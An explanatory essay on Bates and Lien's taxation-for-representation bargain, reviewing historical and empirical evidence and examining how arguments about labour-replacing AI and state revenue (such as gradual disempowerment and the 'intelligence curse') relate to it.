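# Bates and Lien's Bargain of Taxation for Representation, and Its Use in Arguments about AI

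## What did Bates and Lien argue, and how does the bargain work?

Taxation for representation is a bargain in which a ruler gives taxpayers some influence over policy, and in return they pay more tax with less resistance. Many people know the idea from the American colonists' slogan "no taxation without representation", and political scientists also use it to explain why parliaments arose. The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien modeled the bargain formally in 1985. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use a related idea when they ask whether a state funded by the output of machines would still respond to its people.

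Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government may raise more revenue by bargaining than by simply taking what it wants. It may gain by deferring to the policy preferences of the people whose assets it wants to tax, because they then become more willing to pay. This could explain why even a king with soldiers and tax collectors would share power. The more mobile the assets are, the better the terms their owners may get.

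A mobile asset is wealth, such as merchandise or money but not a field, that its owner can move, hide or put to another use to escape a tax. The tax base is the income, wealth or activity that a government taxes, and a mobile tax base tends to shrink as the rate goes up. A concession is a policy, or a share in decisions, that a ruler grants to collect more tax. Representation is an established way for a group to influence government. It need not be democratic, so a council of thirty wool merchants would qualify.

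### The ruler and the owners

Bates (1991) later described the two sides of the bargain in *The Economics of Transitions to Democracy*. The sovereign, once usually a monarch and now typically a political party, alone makes public policy and has the power to extract resources from the economy. Citizens own the land, labour and capital. They care about policy but cannot make it, though what they do with their property affects how much the sovereign can raise.

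Bates also defines private property to suit this set-up. It exists where citizens, not the state, make the choices about capital and labour. Much of the argument depends on this condition, because a sovereign who could direct all production and trade would have little to bargain for.

Bates refers his readers to the 1985 article for the formal argument. In the abstract of its working-paper version, Bates and Lien (1985) present the model as a way to predict both who will bear the new taxes and who will gain control over policy when a government needs more revenue. They base these predictions on owners' differing ability to "employ the market to defect from the tax-levying state", that is, to sell up, ship goods elsewhere or move money into something the state does not tax.

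### An illustration with landowners and merchants

As an illustration that is not from Bates and Lien, suppose that two groups, landowners and merchants, each hold assets worth 100, and that no tax can exceed 50%. Everyone can see the land, so the landowners can withhold nothing and pay 50 whatever the ruler's policy is.

The merchants can hide their goods, and they hide more as the tax rate rises. Under a policy they dislike, they hide a share equal to twice the rate, so at a rate of *t* the ruler collects 100 × *t* × (1 − 2*t*). The ruler collects 12 at a rate of 20%, and also 12 at 30%, because the higher rate applies to fewer visible goods. Revenue is highest at a rate of 25%, which yields 12.5.

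Suppose the ruler adopts the policy the merchants want, perhaps a war to open a trade route, and the merchants respond by withholding only a share equal to the tax rate. Revenue from them becomes 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*). The best rate is then the maximum, 50%, which yields 25.

| Policy | Best rate on merchants | Share they withhold | Revenue from merchants | Revenue from landowners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
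| No concession | 25% | 50% | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Concession to merchants | 50% | 50% | 25 | 50 | 75 |

A ruler who needs 60 can ignore the merchants, but one who needs 70 must concede to them, and one who needs 80 cannot raise that much even by conceding. After the concession, the ruler who needs 70 can raise the missing 20 by taxing the merchants at about 28%, rather than the full 50%. The merchants then face a rate only a little above the old one, hide much less, and have the policy they wanted. All of the additional tax comes from them. The landowners pay half of everything they own and get nothing in return, because no concession to them would raise more tax.

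Mobility alone would not win the merchants a concession. If they hid a share equal to twice the tax rate under every policy, a concession would raise no extra money, and the ruler would have no reason to make one. The ruler gains only if a change in policy leads taxpayers to withhold less, which merchants in this example can do but landowners cannot.

Revenue dependence, the extent to which a government needs money from a given group to do what it wants, can change even when the group's power to withhold does not. If the same ruler gains a silver mine that brings in 10 a year, the merchants can hide their goods as easily as before, but the ruler now needs only 60 from taxes and can drop the concession. Income like the mine's is a rent, meaning income from control of a scarce resource above what is needed to keep the resource in use. A rentier state lives mainly on rents, such as oil revenue,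 rather than on taxes on its people.

### From a favour to a parliament

The history of parliaments in Western Europe motivated Bates and Lien's model. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) retell the English part of that history in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. By the seventeenth century, economic power had moved from a small elite whose estates grew crops that officials could easily count to wool producers, merchants and financiers, whose wealth was hard to count and therefore to tax. Monarchs needed money to hold power at home and fight wars abroad, but they could no longer get it by predation. They had to answer to a larger part of society, especially the new rich of the towns. Clark and colleagues connect this with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced one king with another and became much stronger.

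The bargain may be older than that. In his 1991 essay, Bates cites histories of war finance under Edward I, of the taxes on personal property that English parliaments granted between 1290 and 1334, and of royal taxation in fourteenth-century France. Owners can move or hide personal property, so taxes on it are a natural place to look for the bargain. The historical support for this account is disputed. A research brief from the Scholars Strategy Network instead traces England's constitutional state to a government strong enough to make its most privileged citizens pay taxes.

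A ruler who wants the merchants' money could simply give them their trade war, without setting up a parliament that will limit the ruler for years afterwards. Clark and colleagues point to a common explanation in the literature for why a ruler would set one up anyway. Citizens have leverage only while the government depends on them. If it might find another source of money later, they have good reason to doubt that it will keep its word, and they may move their assets now. By creating an institution that can bind it in future, the government makes its promise believable and gets the investment today. On this reasoning, taxpayers who fear losing their leverage have a reason to demand a parliament while they still have that leverage.

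### Who gets the concessions

Bates and Lien maintain that their analysis helps explain the limits of political democracy as well as its origins. The ruler in the model wants revenue, not consent for its own sake, so control over policy passes to "specific fractions of the private sector", those whose assets are worth taxing and can be moved out of the ruler's reach. People who own little, or whose property cannot be moved, have no part in the bargain unless they happen to want the same policies as the people who do. Bates and Lien describe the model as an attempt to use neo-classical economics to explore themes that Marxist writers had developed most clearly.

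The Marxist connection is easier to see in Clark and colleagues' version. Owners of capital can have great influence over a government without making demands, because governments of every party need their investment and the owners can take it elsewhere. Workers find it harder to leave. Clark and colleagues add that even if the government depended equally on labour and capital, capital would have more influence because it could leave more easily. Their example is the financial crisis of 2008, when the US government rescued the banks quickly but helped the carmakers slowly and reluctantly, in part, they think, because finance could more credibly leave. This example is only suggestive, since the fear that failing banks would bring down the rest of the economy could also explain the quick rescue.

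Bates and Lien extend their model to urban politics and the politics of development. The model suits cities well because a firm can move to another city much more cheaply than to another country. A council that needs the firm's taxes therefore has reason to court it, and less reason to court residents who cannot afford to move. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929 as an example from a developing country. Its governments took care of industries that relied on sophisticated technology and highly skilled people, who had other options, and preyed on the general population. The bargain held for half a century, but most Mexicans gained no representation from it.

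### Why would anyone pay willingly?

The merchant example depends on an unexplained assumption that a favourable policy would lead the merchants to hide less. A merchant who likes the new trade route still saves money by hiding his goods and letting the others pay for the war. If they all do this, the ruler makes the concession and collects nothing extra.

The political scientist Margaret Levi, whose 1988 book *Of Rule and Revenue* dealt with the same exchange, explains why people pay. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) uses the term quasi-voluntary compliance for cases where the law requires people to comply but they do so out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. They pay because the government keeps its promises, because its procedures are fair by the standards of their place and time, and because they can see that it is able and willing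 to punish those who do not pay. The threat of punishment deters the merchant who hides his goods, and it also reassures honest taxpayers that others are not taking advantage of them.

Levi argues that how much coercion a state needs depends on what people believe about it. People who consider the government untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only under force. People who trust it comply if others have to as well. People who also consider it legitimate, meaning that widely shared principles justify how it holds power and makes policy, comply without force and without assurance that others will.

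More people have leverage in this account than in Bates and Lien's. A peasant with no money abroad can still shirk or evade, and Levi counts tax evasion as one way people may oppose a government, though she warns that it can also come from greed, laziness or ignorance. A ruler who depends on many small payments therefore has some reason to treat many people fairly. The evidence for this is limited. Using the Afrobarometer opinion surveys, Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler found signs that trustworthy government can make people more willing to pay tax, which in turn would fund better government. But they relied on what people said about paying and had no measure of how much tax those people paid.

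### Need and exit as separate conditions

Clark and colleagues separate the two factors in the silver mine case. They start from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman asked how people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They may leave (exit), complain (voice) or stay. Clark and colleagues turn this into a game between a government and a citizen. Bates and Lien had distinguished their argument from Hirschman's, but Clark and colleagues consider it fully consistent with their reworked version of his.

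The game begins after the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. If she exits, she gets a payoff *E* and the government keeps the 1. If she stays and accepts the loss, she gets 0, and the government keeps the 1 and also gets *L*, the value to it of a citizen who stays. She can also complain, at a cost *c*. The government then either gives back what it took, which leaves it with *L*, or ignores her, in which case she decides whether to exit or stay. Exit includes moving savings in response to a tax and working less, as well as emigrating.

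Working backwards from her last choice gives the solution. If *E* is zero or less, she will stay even when the government ignores her, so it ignores her and keeps everything. If *E* is above zero, she will leave if ignored. The government then compares the 1 it has taken with the *L* it would lose, and gives way only if *L* is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call such a government dependent, and one for which *L* is 1 or less autonomous. A citizen therefore wins only when she can leave *and* the government values her staying more than what it took. Even then, she may leave without complaining if leaving is attractive enough or complaining is burdensome enough, as wealthy parents do when they could force a public school to improve but send their children to a private one.

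In a second version, the government raises a tax from a low rate to a high one. Owners need one period to withdraw their money, so the government can collect the high tax once. It does better by keeping the low rate if a long run of low taxes is worth more to it than that single high payment. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the government puts on revenue one period ahead. Then *δ* must be at least 1 minus the ratio of the low rate to the high one. With rates of 20% and 40%, the government must value next year's revenue at least half as much as this year's. An urgent need for money therefore does not always help the taxpayer, since a king who expects to lose his throne within the year has little reason to protect next year's customs receipts.

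East Germany shows that a government can depend on its citizens and still ignore them if they cannot leave. By 1961 its rulers knew that the economy relied on these citizens, and they built the Berlin Wall to keep them in. This let the rulers ignore them for decades. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and crowds were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. The ruling party gave in and opened the Wall.

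Resource revenue can produce the reverse, where citizens can exit but the government does not depend on them. Clark and colleagues argue that a government with enough oil money has little need to accept limits on its power in return for taxes, however easily its citizens could move their wealth. In their model, the effect depends on the share of revenue that comes from the resource, not the size of the reserves. They also expect such income to do more to prevent democracy from emerging than to destroy it where it exists, and they name Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries whose democratic institutions were well established before the money arrived.

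Clark and colleagues assume in their game that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together, which is more plausible for thirty merchants than for thirty million wage earners. The game also implies that the bargain will be hard to observe. In the version where the government first decides whether to take anything, a government that depends on citizens with a good exit option takes nothing, so they never have to complain. Protests and petitions are therefore a poor measure of taxpayers' influence, since a population may be quiet because it is powerful or because it is trapped, as the East Germans were until 1989.

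## Does taxation in fact bring representation?

The bargain is hard to observe, so researchers have had to look for it indirectly. They have argued longest about medieval England, the case the idea came from. Some have compared states funded by taxes with states funded by oil or other rents, and a few have run experiments on people who face a new tax.

### Were English kings weak or strong?

In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis (2015) argues that Parliament became a lasting institution because the English crown was strong enough to make the most powerful people in the country attend it and pay taxes. She calls this "compellence". Her argument is nearly the opposite of the usual account, in which English kings shared power because they were weak, while French kings needed to make fewer concessions.

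English nobles held their land from the king, and a noble who ignored a summons to Parliament risked a penalty. Towns and counties had to send representatives at their own expense, with full legal power to commit everyone at home. This power came from Roman law, under which an agent in court could bind his client. It mainly helped the king, because a town could not reject a tax after its representative had agreed to it. Few early representatives served more than once. But by the early 1400s, outsiders wanted the seats so badly that new laws were needed to keep them out. The nobles could not escape the king's taxes, so they had good reason to organise in Parliament, where he asked for them.

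Boucoyannis's best evidence is the timing. By her figures, King John raised more than six times as much between 1199 and 1216, after inflation, as his predecessor had over thirty years. The barons' revolt and Magna Carta came near the end of that period, in 1215, and she dates the first acknowledged Parliament to 1216. In *Medieval Institutions*, an essay on her later book, she adds that English kings were already extracting two to three times as much as French kings before Parliament emerged. She also doubts that taxation was regular enough to sustain an institution. At most a third of meetings before 1350 were about tax, and only 15% in the two decades before the "Model Parliament" of 1295. Parliament was also a high court, and the demand for justice was constant.

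French assemblies bargained harder but gained less. Their deputies often said that they could not agree to a tax without consulting their towns, and some assemblies even won refunds when a threatened war did not happen. In 1355 the Estates, the French counterpart of Parliament, offered money for defence in return for regular meetings and control over how the crown collected and spent the tax. The bargain was explicit, but it failed because the nobles did not comply. In *Kings as Judges* (2021), Boucoyannis links the decline of the national Estates-General, which did not meet between 1614 and 1789, to the tax privileges of the nobility.

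### What can Bates and Lien answer?

Countries with established consent had heavier taxes. Boucoyannis considers this a puzzle for the bargaining view, but the 1985 model predicts it, since the ruler concedes in order to collect more. It is harder to explain with the model why English revenue was so high before there was a parliament to grant it.

She also accepts that bargaining may matter later, when an existing institution has to survive, take in new groups or gain new powers. Her view is therefore compatible with Bates and Lien's account of the seventeenth century, when Parliament gained control over much more of the crown's revenue. In *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance*, Moore (2007) cites figures showing that Parliament authorised a quarter of this revenue between 1560 and 1640, and 97% between 1689 and 1714.

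Evidence from the thirteenth century supports Bates and Lien less well, even for wool, the main trading commodity of the time. Under pressure from his barons, Edward I abolished a heavy wool tax in 1297, but he brought it back in 1303. Parliament fought the tax for the next forty years and won a say over it, but failed to get rid of it.

Newer data on towns give a defender more evidence. *Window of Opportunity* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2023) covers 44 European monarchies and dates each parliament from the year when non-noble townspeople first joined a council with power over taxes. In every case, self-governing towns came first. Once a monarchy had such towns, it was more likely to found a parliament if it fought more often. A monarchy that averaged one conflict a year over 25 years had a yearly chance of founding a parliament 5.6 percentage points higher than one that never fought. If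 the peaceful monarchy had no chance, the warlike one would have a 76% chance over the 25 years. The estimates control for fixed differences between monarchies and for shocks that hit all of them at once, but Cox and colleagues do not claim to have shown that war caused parliaments.

Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer (2022) assembled records on 554 English towns for *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments*. Many trading towns obtained the right to collect their own taxes and enforce the law. They paid the crown more in exchange, according to *The economic origins of self-governance* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. These towns were also about 40 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar towns to be summoned directly to Parliament. This is close to the bargain Bates and Lien described, although the king may have granted both favours to the towns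 he already found most useful.

Neither study fully answers Boucoyannis, who asks why England's parliament became the centre of government when those of León and France did not. Cox and colleagues count a parliament from its first meeting, whether or not it met regularly afterwards, so the Spanish kingdom of León has one from 1188, England from 1265 and France from 1302. The towns' leverage also differs from that in the 1985 model, where it comes from being able to move wealth out of the king's reach. In Cox and colleagues' account, the towns had leverage largely because they collected the taxes and could delay doing so.

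Her evidence is also limited. The book compares 13 main cases, but she could rarely measure royal strength in numbers, and the 2015 article takes the crown's early strength as given. The two accounts may explain different things. It seems that royal strength better explains why the English Parliament lasted, while the need for revenue better explains when rulers brought towns into representative assemblies.

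### How early states paid for themselves

The archaeologist Gary Feinman makes a much broader claim in *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation*, an essay published by the Observatory. He writes that representation emerges when governments rely on their people for money and withers when governments stop doing so.

The study behind the essay is more cautious. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 cases from 31 polities, including Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley. It scored each case for autocracy on a scale from 0 to 6, using evidence such as palace size and ordinary people's access to large public spaces. It also scored how each government paid for itself, separating external from internal sources of revenue. External sources were those a ruler could monopolise, such as mines,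 trade routes, royal estates and slave labour. Internal sources included taxes on local produce, labour and markets.

Differences in external financing accounted for about 54% of the variation in autocracy (R² = 0.537), compared with 11% for population size. The result for internal financing alone was weaker, because every government in the sample drew some support from its own people. Spectacular public ritual accounted for slightly more of the variation than external financing did, about 59%, although Feinman calls financing the strongest predictor of whether rulers share power. Few people would expect ending public rituals to make a ruler share power, so a strong correlation alone does not show that changing how a government is financed would do so.

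These figures compare two variables at a time, in cases the researchers chose and coded themselves. Seven of the 40 cases are Rome at different dates. The measures also overlap somewhat, since a ruler who owns slave estates already has a great deal of power. The study therefore shows an association between a ruler's independent income and autocracy, but cannot show which came first.

It also provides little evidence about mobile assets. Crops and local labour count as internal revenue, but in the 1985 model, people who cannot move or hide what they have get no concessions. If rulers who tax farmers tend to share power, their dependence on many people may matter more than those people's ability to move their wealth elsewhere.

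### Taxes and oil in modern countries

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link statistically in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He distinguished between the idea that people demand representation whenever taxes rise and the idea that they demand it only when taxes rise relative to the services they receive. He found support for the second, since higher taxes relative to government services tended to make countries more democratic, but higher taxes alone did not.

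Ross's result fits an explanation based on grievance better than one based on exchange. Merchants in Bates and Lien's bargain pay more because they like what the ruler is doing, whereas in Ross's data democracy tends to follow when people pay more for the same services or the same amount for fewer services. The main weakness of this evidence is that governments do not change taxes and services at random. A regime in an economic crisis may raise taxes and cut spending, and then fall because of the crisis.

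Moore thinks that, other things being equal, dependence on general taxation improves government, but he warns that the effect is not automatic. Governments in poor countries often have reasons to tax by force, which can damage their relations with citizens without making officials more accountable. He also points out that taxes have funded almost all the spending of rich democracies for decades, so researchers have little variation to study among them. Much of the research has looked instead at countries with oil.

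That research is about the resource curse, the disputed claim that natural resources tend to make a country's economy or politics worse. If oil money frees rulers from depending on taxpayers, oil states should be less democratic, and many studies had found that, on average, they were. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, objected that oil states differ from other countries in many ways, so comparing countries cannot show the effect of oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. The study appeared in a leading journal in 2011 and became the main challenge to the idea of a political resource curse.

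Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and models. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but governments then gained control of it. Andersen and Ross argue that Haber and Menaldo missed the change partly because they assumed that oil had the same effect for 200 years.

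Splitting a long period at the point where the results change can produce a pattern from noise, but the nationalisation of oil industries gives an independent reason to expect a break here. The bargain predicts one too, since oil that enriches a foreign company does not free a ruler from relying on taxpayers. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall also found a negative relationship between oil wealth and democracy, but only after the nationalisations. He dealt with gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and carries the uncertainty into the final estimate.

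Oil production is still an imperfect measure of what a government receives. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (2018), Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal measured revenue dependence more directly, using a new cross-country dataset from the International Centre for Tax and Development. They found that greater reliance on non-tax revenue went with less democracy, even when they used the kinds of methods that had led others to doubt the curse. But weak administration could explain part of the relationship. A state too disorganised to collect taxes will also get a larger share of its money from other sources, even if it has no more oil than before.

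### What do people do when the state tries to tax them?

Experiments can separate the effect of a tax from the effect of the kind of government that imposes it. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), the economist Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most residents had never paid a formal tax. The provincial government sent collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. About 11.6% of owners paid in those neighbourhoods, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

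Weigel then measured whether people attended government town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government's performance. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Since nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods did not pay, the state's attempt to tax people may have mattered more than payment. Because the neighbourhoods were chosen at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between countries. But the study covered only one city over a fairly short time, and people were using channels that the government had already opened.

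For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler ran a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in a district of Java, Indonesia. She randomly varied whether participants thought of the local budget as coming from their taxes or from a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the government and to act against the politicians in office. Paler did not change what anyone paid, so her result is about how people think of public money, and a single campaign may not have much effect on how they behave years later.

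Both experiments test whether taxed citizens make demands, but not whether a ruler gives anything to people with mobile assets. The demand in Kananga came from owners of houses. Houses cannot move, but most of the owners still withheld the tax, because the state had so little power to collect it. This fits Levi's broader account, in which ordinary people can also refuse to comply, better than it fits the contrast between merchants and landowners.

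### Why did Oman share its oil money?

Rulers who have oil money and do not need taxes differ greatly in how they treat their people. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which have both had large oil rents for their size. Oman built schools and clinics for most of its population. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family and its allies grew rich, and most people received little of the money.

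Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. In the 1960s and 1970s, left-wing rebels in Oman's Dhofar region wanted to overthrow the monarchy and offered people a different kind of state. The regime fought them with foreign help and also began spending its oil money on welfare to win over the population. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable movement.

Two countries are too few to settle the matter, so Eibl and Hertog also tested the argument with data from around the world. They compared welfare after such threats with estimates of what it would have been without them. Movements that sought to take over the central government led to more generous welfare in oil-rich states, but the effect did not appear in oil-poor ones. Revolts do not happen at random, and a state that faces one may differ from its neighbours in other ways. Still, the finding counts against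 any simple claim that a ruler who does not need taxpayers will neglect them, because fear of losing power can give such a ruler another reason to spend money on people.

Omanis did not gain representation, however. The sultan gave them schools and hospitals but kept control over policy. A study that used health or education to measure a government's responsiveness would rate Oman highly, even though its people had gained very little power to make the government keep providing these services.

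### What researchers have tested directly

Some steps in Bates and Lien's 1985 argument have better evidence than others. Researchers have paid the most attention to the link between a ruler's need for money and shared power, in work on medieval war and modern oil revenue. They can measure the need fairly directly, but must infer the bargain from what happened to institutions afterwards.

There is less evidence that a concession makes taxpayers pay more. The closest case is the English trading towns, which gained self-government and paid the crown more in return. But the records do not show how much these towns would have withheld if the king had refused.

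None of these studies directly tests Bates and Lien's most distinctive prediction, that owners of more mobile assets get better terms, because none measured how easily different taxpayers could move or hide their wealth and compared what each group got from the ruler. To do so, researchers would need a case where some people's assets became easier to move for reasons unrelated to politics, and a record of what the government then offered them.

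## How do arguments about AI use the bargain?

Writers on AI have taken up the part of the bargain that concerns a ruler's need for money, and have mostly left out the mobility of assets. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI replaces most human labour.
2. Public revenue shifts from taxes on workers to taxes on AI profits.
3. The state therefore needs its citizens less.
4. It then serves them less, or heeds them less.

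*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever seizes power, because all three would come to depend less on people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, April 2025) is named for its claim that labour-replacing AI will remove the incentive of states and companies to invest in people.

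### The argument step by step

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace a company's staff from the bottom up. In their 2030 illustration, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The company stops hiring juniors and later lays off one layer of managers after another. They call this the default path for large white-collar firms, though regulation, unions or sceptical managers could slow it. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, leaving them nowhere to move. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Even in the milder of their two scenarios, this share gradually falls toward zero.

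*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that governments will rely increasingly on corporate taxes from companies that build or use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine compare this with the share that oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) and Saudi Arabia (75%), and suggest that the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' revenue starts to look like that of these oil producers. Kulveit and colleagues treat the shift as almost automatic, reasoning that if AI systems produce a large part of output, they will also generate a large part of tax revenue.

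Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt. AI would remove the first reason and might weaken the second. Kulveit and colleagues' longer list of what citizens supply includes taxes, soldiers who may refuse an order, officials who use discretion in applying the law, and widespread voluntary compliance. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if they are wrong about taxes.

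The two works differ most in the last step. Drago and Laine mainly predict that the state will do less for people. A government that earns nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund schools, even though parents may still want human teachers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will have less influence over the state. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure representation and would lose less by rolling back civil liberties. If it shared out the AI wealth, people would depend on it for income, while it would no longer need their taxes. This version is closer to Bates and Lien's model, in which taxpayers win influence over policy. A state can provide schools without giving people that influence, as Oman does.

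Drago and Laine discuss Oman and acknowledge that Norway escaped the resource curse because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. Later versions of the argument can be less careful. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, calls Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is hard to believe of Oman, where child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to figures quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*.

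### An earlier argument without the taxes

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, had already argued in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that automation could undo democracy. Democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for only about two hundred. Garfinkel explained the change using the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who look at what elites had to fear. Industrialisation made the rich less afraid of what voters would do. It also brought workers together in cities and mass armies, where they could threaten a government or refuse to fight for it. If machines did the work and put down protests, these threats would lose their force. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments might demand radical redistribution.

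In Garfinkel's account, people have leverage because their labour is valuable, and public revenue plays almost no part. Mobile capital makes the rich more willing to accept majority rule, whereas in Bates and Lien's 1985 model it wins concessions from a ruler. A carmaker, for example, can threaten to build its next factory elsewhere, which limits how much voters can take from its owners, so the owners have less reason to resist democracy.

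*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) has since modelled a related idea. In the model, automation makes revolt more likely by increasing inequality between workers and the owners of capital. A state that represents the owners can respond with redistribution or repression. Workers' only leverage is the threat of revolt, and the state uses taxes to buy them off. A falling labour share could therefore endanger democracy even if the state never became less dependent on workers' taxes.

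### Did these writers take the idea from Bates and Lien?

There is little sign that either *The Intelligence Curse* or Kulveit and colleagues drew on Bates and Lien's 1985 article. *The Intelligence Curse* asks why a state would seek money from its people when it can get it from natural resources, and cites two 1997 works in a note, one by Terry Lynn Karl, a political scientist who studied oil states, and one by Miguel Centeno, a sociologist who studied war and taxation in Latin America. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly on how states' reliance on citizens made institutions more inclusive, Levi on voluntary compliance, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani on rentier states. They refer to a "taxation-representation" relationship but do not cite the 1985 article for it.

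RePEc, an index of economics research, lists dozens of works that cite Bates and Lien. None has a title about AI, although the index is incomplete. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of how automation could affect democracy, may have an indirect link to Bates and Lien. Von Knebel writes that governments needed higher taxes to pay for wars and that citizens demanded the vote in return. On the cost of war, von Knebel cites a 2023 work by Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender, who published an article that year that RePEc lists as citing Bates and Lien.

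The bargain itself appears in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), which argues that a government has more reason to offer taxpayers something in return when it needs their money. But the paper is about governments using AI to collect taxes and design tax policy, not about AI replacing taxpayers.

The AI arguments therefore resemble Bates and Lien's reasoning and draw on related research, but they are not applications of the 1985 model. Drago and Laine come closest to the model's other half, the power to leave, when they discuss companies. They suggest that Silicon Valley technology firms offer their staff free meals and laundry partly because the staff could leave for a competitor.

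### Would AI fill the treasury?

The comparison with oil can mislead, because oil money usually adds to what a government already collects from wages. AI that replaces workers would create a new source of revenue but reduce what the government collects from wages. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to an article from Brookings, a research institution in Washington.

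Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour can raise. Let *s* be the labour share, and let *ε* measure how strongly people cut back their work as the tax rises. The maximum, as a share of output, is *s* / (1 + *εs*). If *ε* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% when it is 10%. All US taxes come to about 25% of output, which labour taxes could not raise once the labour share fell below about 29%. Korinek and Lockwood add that output might grow so much that workers' total earnings, and the tax on them, rose even as the labour share fell.

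They also expect a stage missing from the AI arguments. At first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming, so the best main tax is a consumption tax. Taxes on AI capital become the main tax only later, if AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A government must then decide how much of this capital to tax away each year and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of the problem, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%.

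These recommendations are for a government that wants to maximise welfare, and real governments may act differently. A state funded by consumption taxes would collect money from nearly everyone, but this contradicts the second step of the AI argument less than it seems to, because a person who lives on government payments and returns part of them in sales tax adds nothing to the treasury on balance. Korinek and Lockwood show that, once nobody earns a wage, a constant consumption tax amounts to a tax on the wealth people started with. The state would then depend on people who own wealth, and former workers without any would contribute little.

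Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model a less extreme case for the public finances of the 27 EU countries in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. These governments tax labour income at 37% on average and capital income at 19.6%, so they lose revenue when income moves from workers to capital. In the main scenario, the share of tasks done by capital rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and by 2.5 in public services. The economy grows by 12%, while tax receipts grow more slowly. If public services keep up with demand, the deficit rises by 0.87% of value added, a measure close to national income.

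If governments instead freeze public services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.54% of value added. A shortfall therefore depends partly on whether the state gives people the services they want, and ignoring what they want would save it about 2.4% of value added. Some countries may get no windfall even if they freeze services, because if foreign investors own all the new capital and pay tax on it only in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added whether or not services grow.

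Bastani and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Their model assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work, so it cannot represent the mass displacement in the first step of the AI argument. The model does suggest that Europe is far from resembling a rentier state. Their figures imply that the change would reduce labour tax revenue from about 19% of value added to 17.5% and raise capital tax revenue from about 9% to 10%. At current tax rates, capital taxes would raise more revenue than labour taxes only if the labour share fell from 52% to about 35%.

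### Outside revenue in the merchant example

A windfall from AI, if one came, would work like the silver mine in the earlier example of the landowners and merchants. An extra 10 from taxes on AI profits would raise the ruler's revenue to 72.5, which is more than the 70 needed, so the ruler would not have to concede anything to the merchants.

| Outside revenue | Total without concession | Total with concession | Gain from conceding | Gain in percent |
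|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 72.5 | 85 | 12.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 162.5 | 175 | 12.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1,062.5 | 1,075 | 12.5 | 1% |

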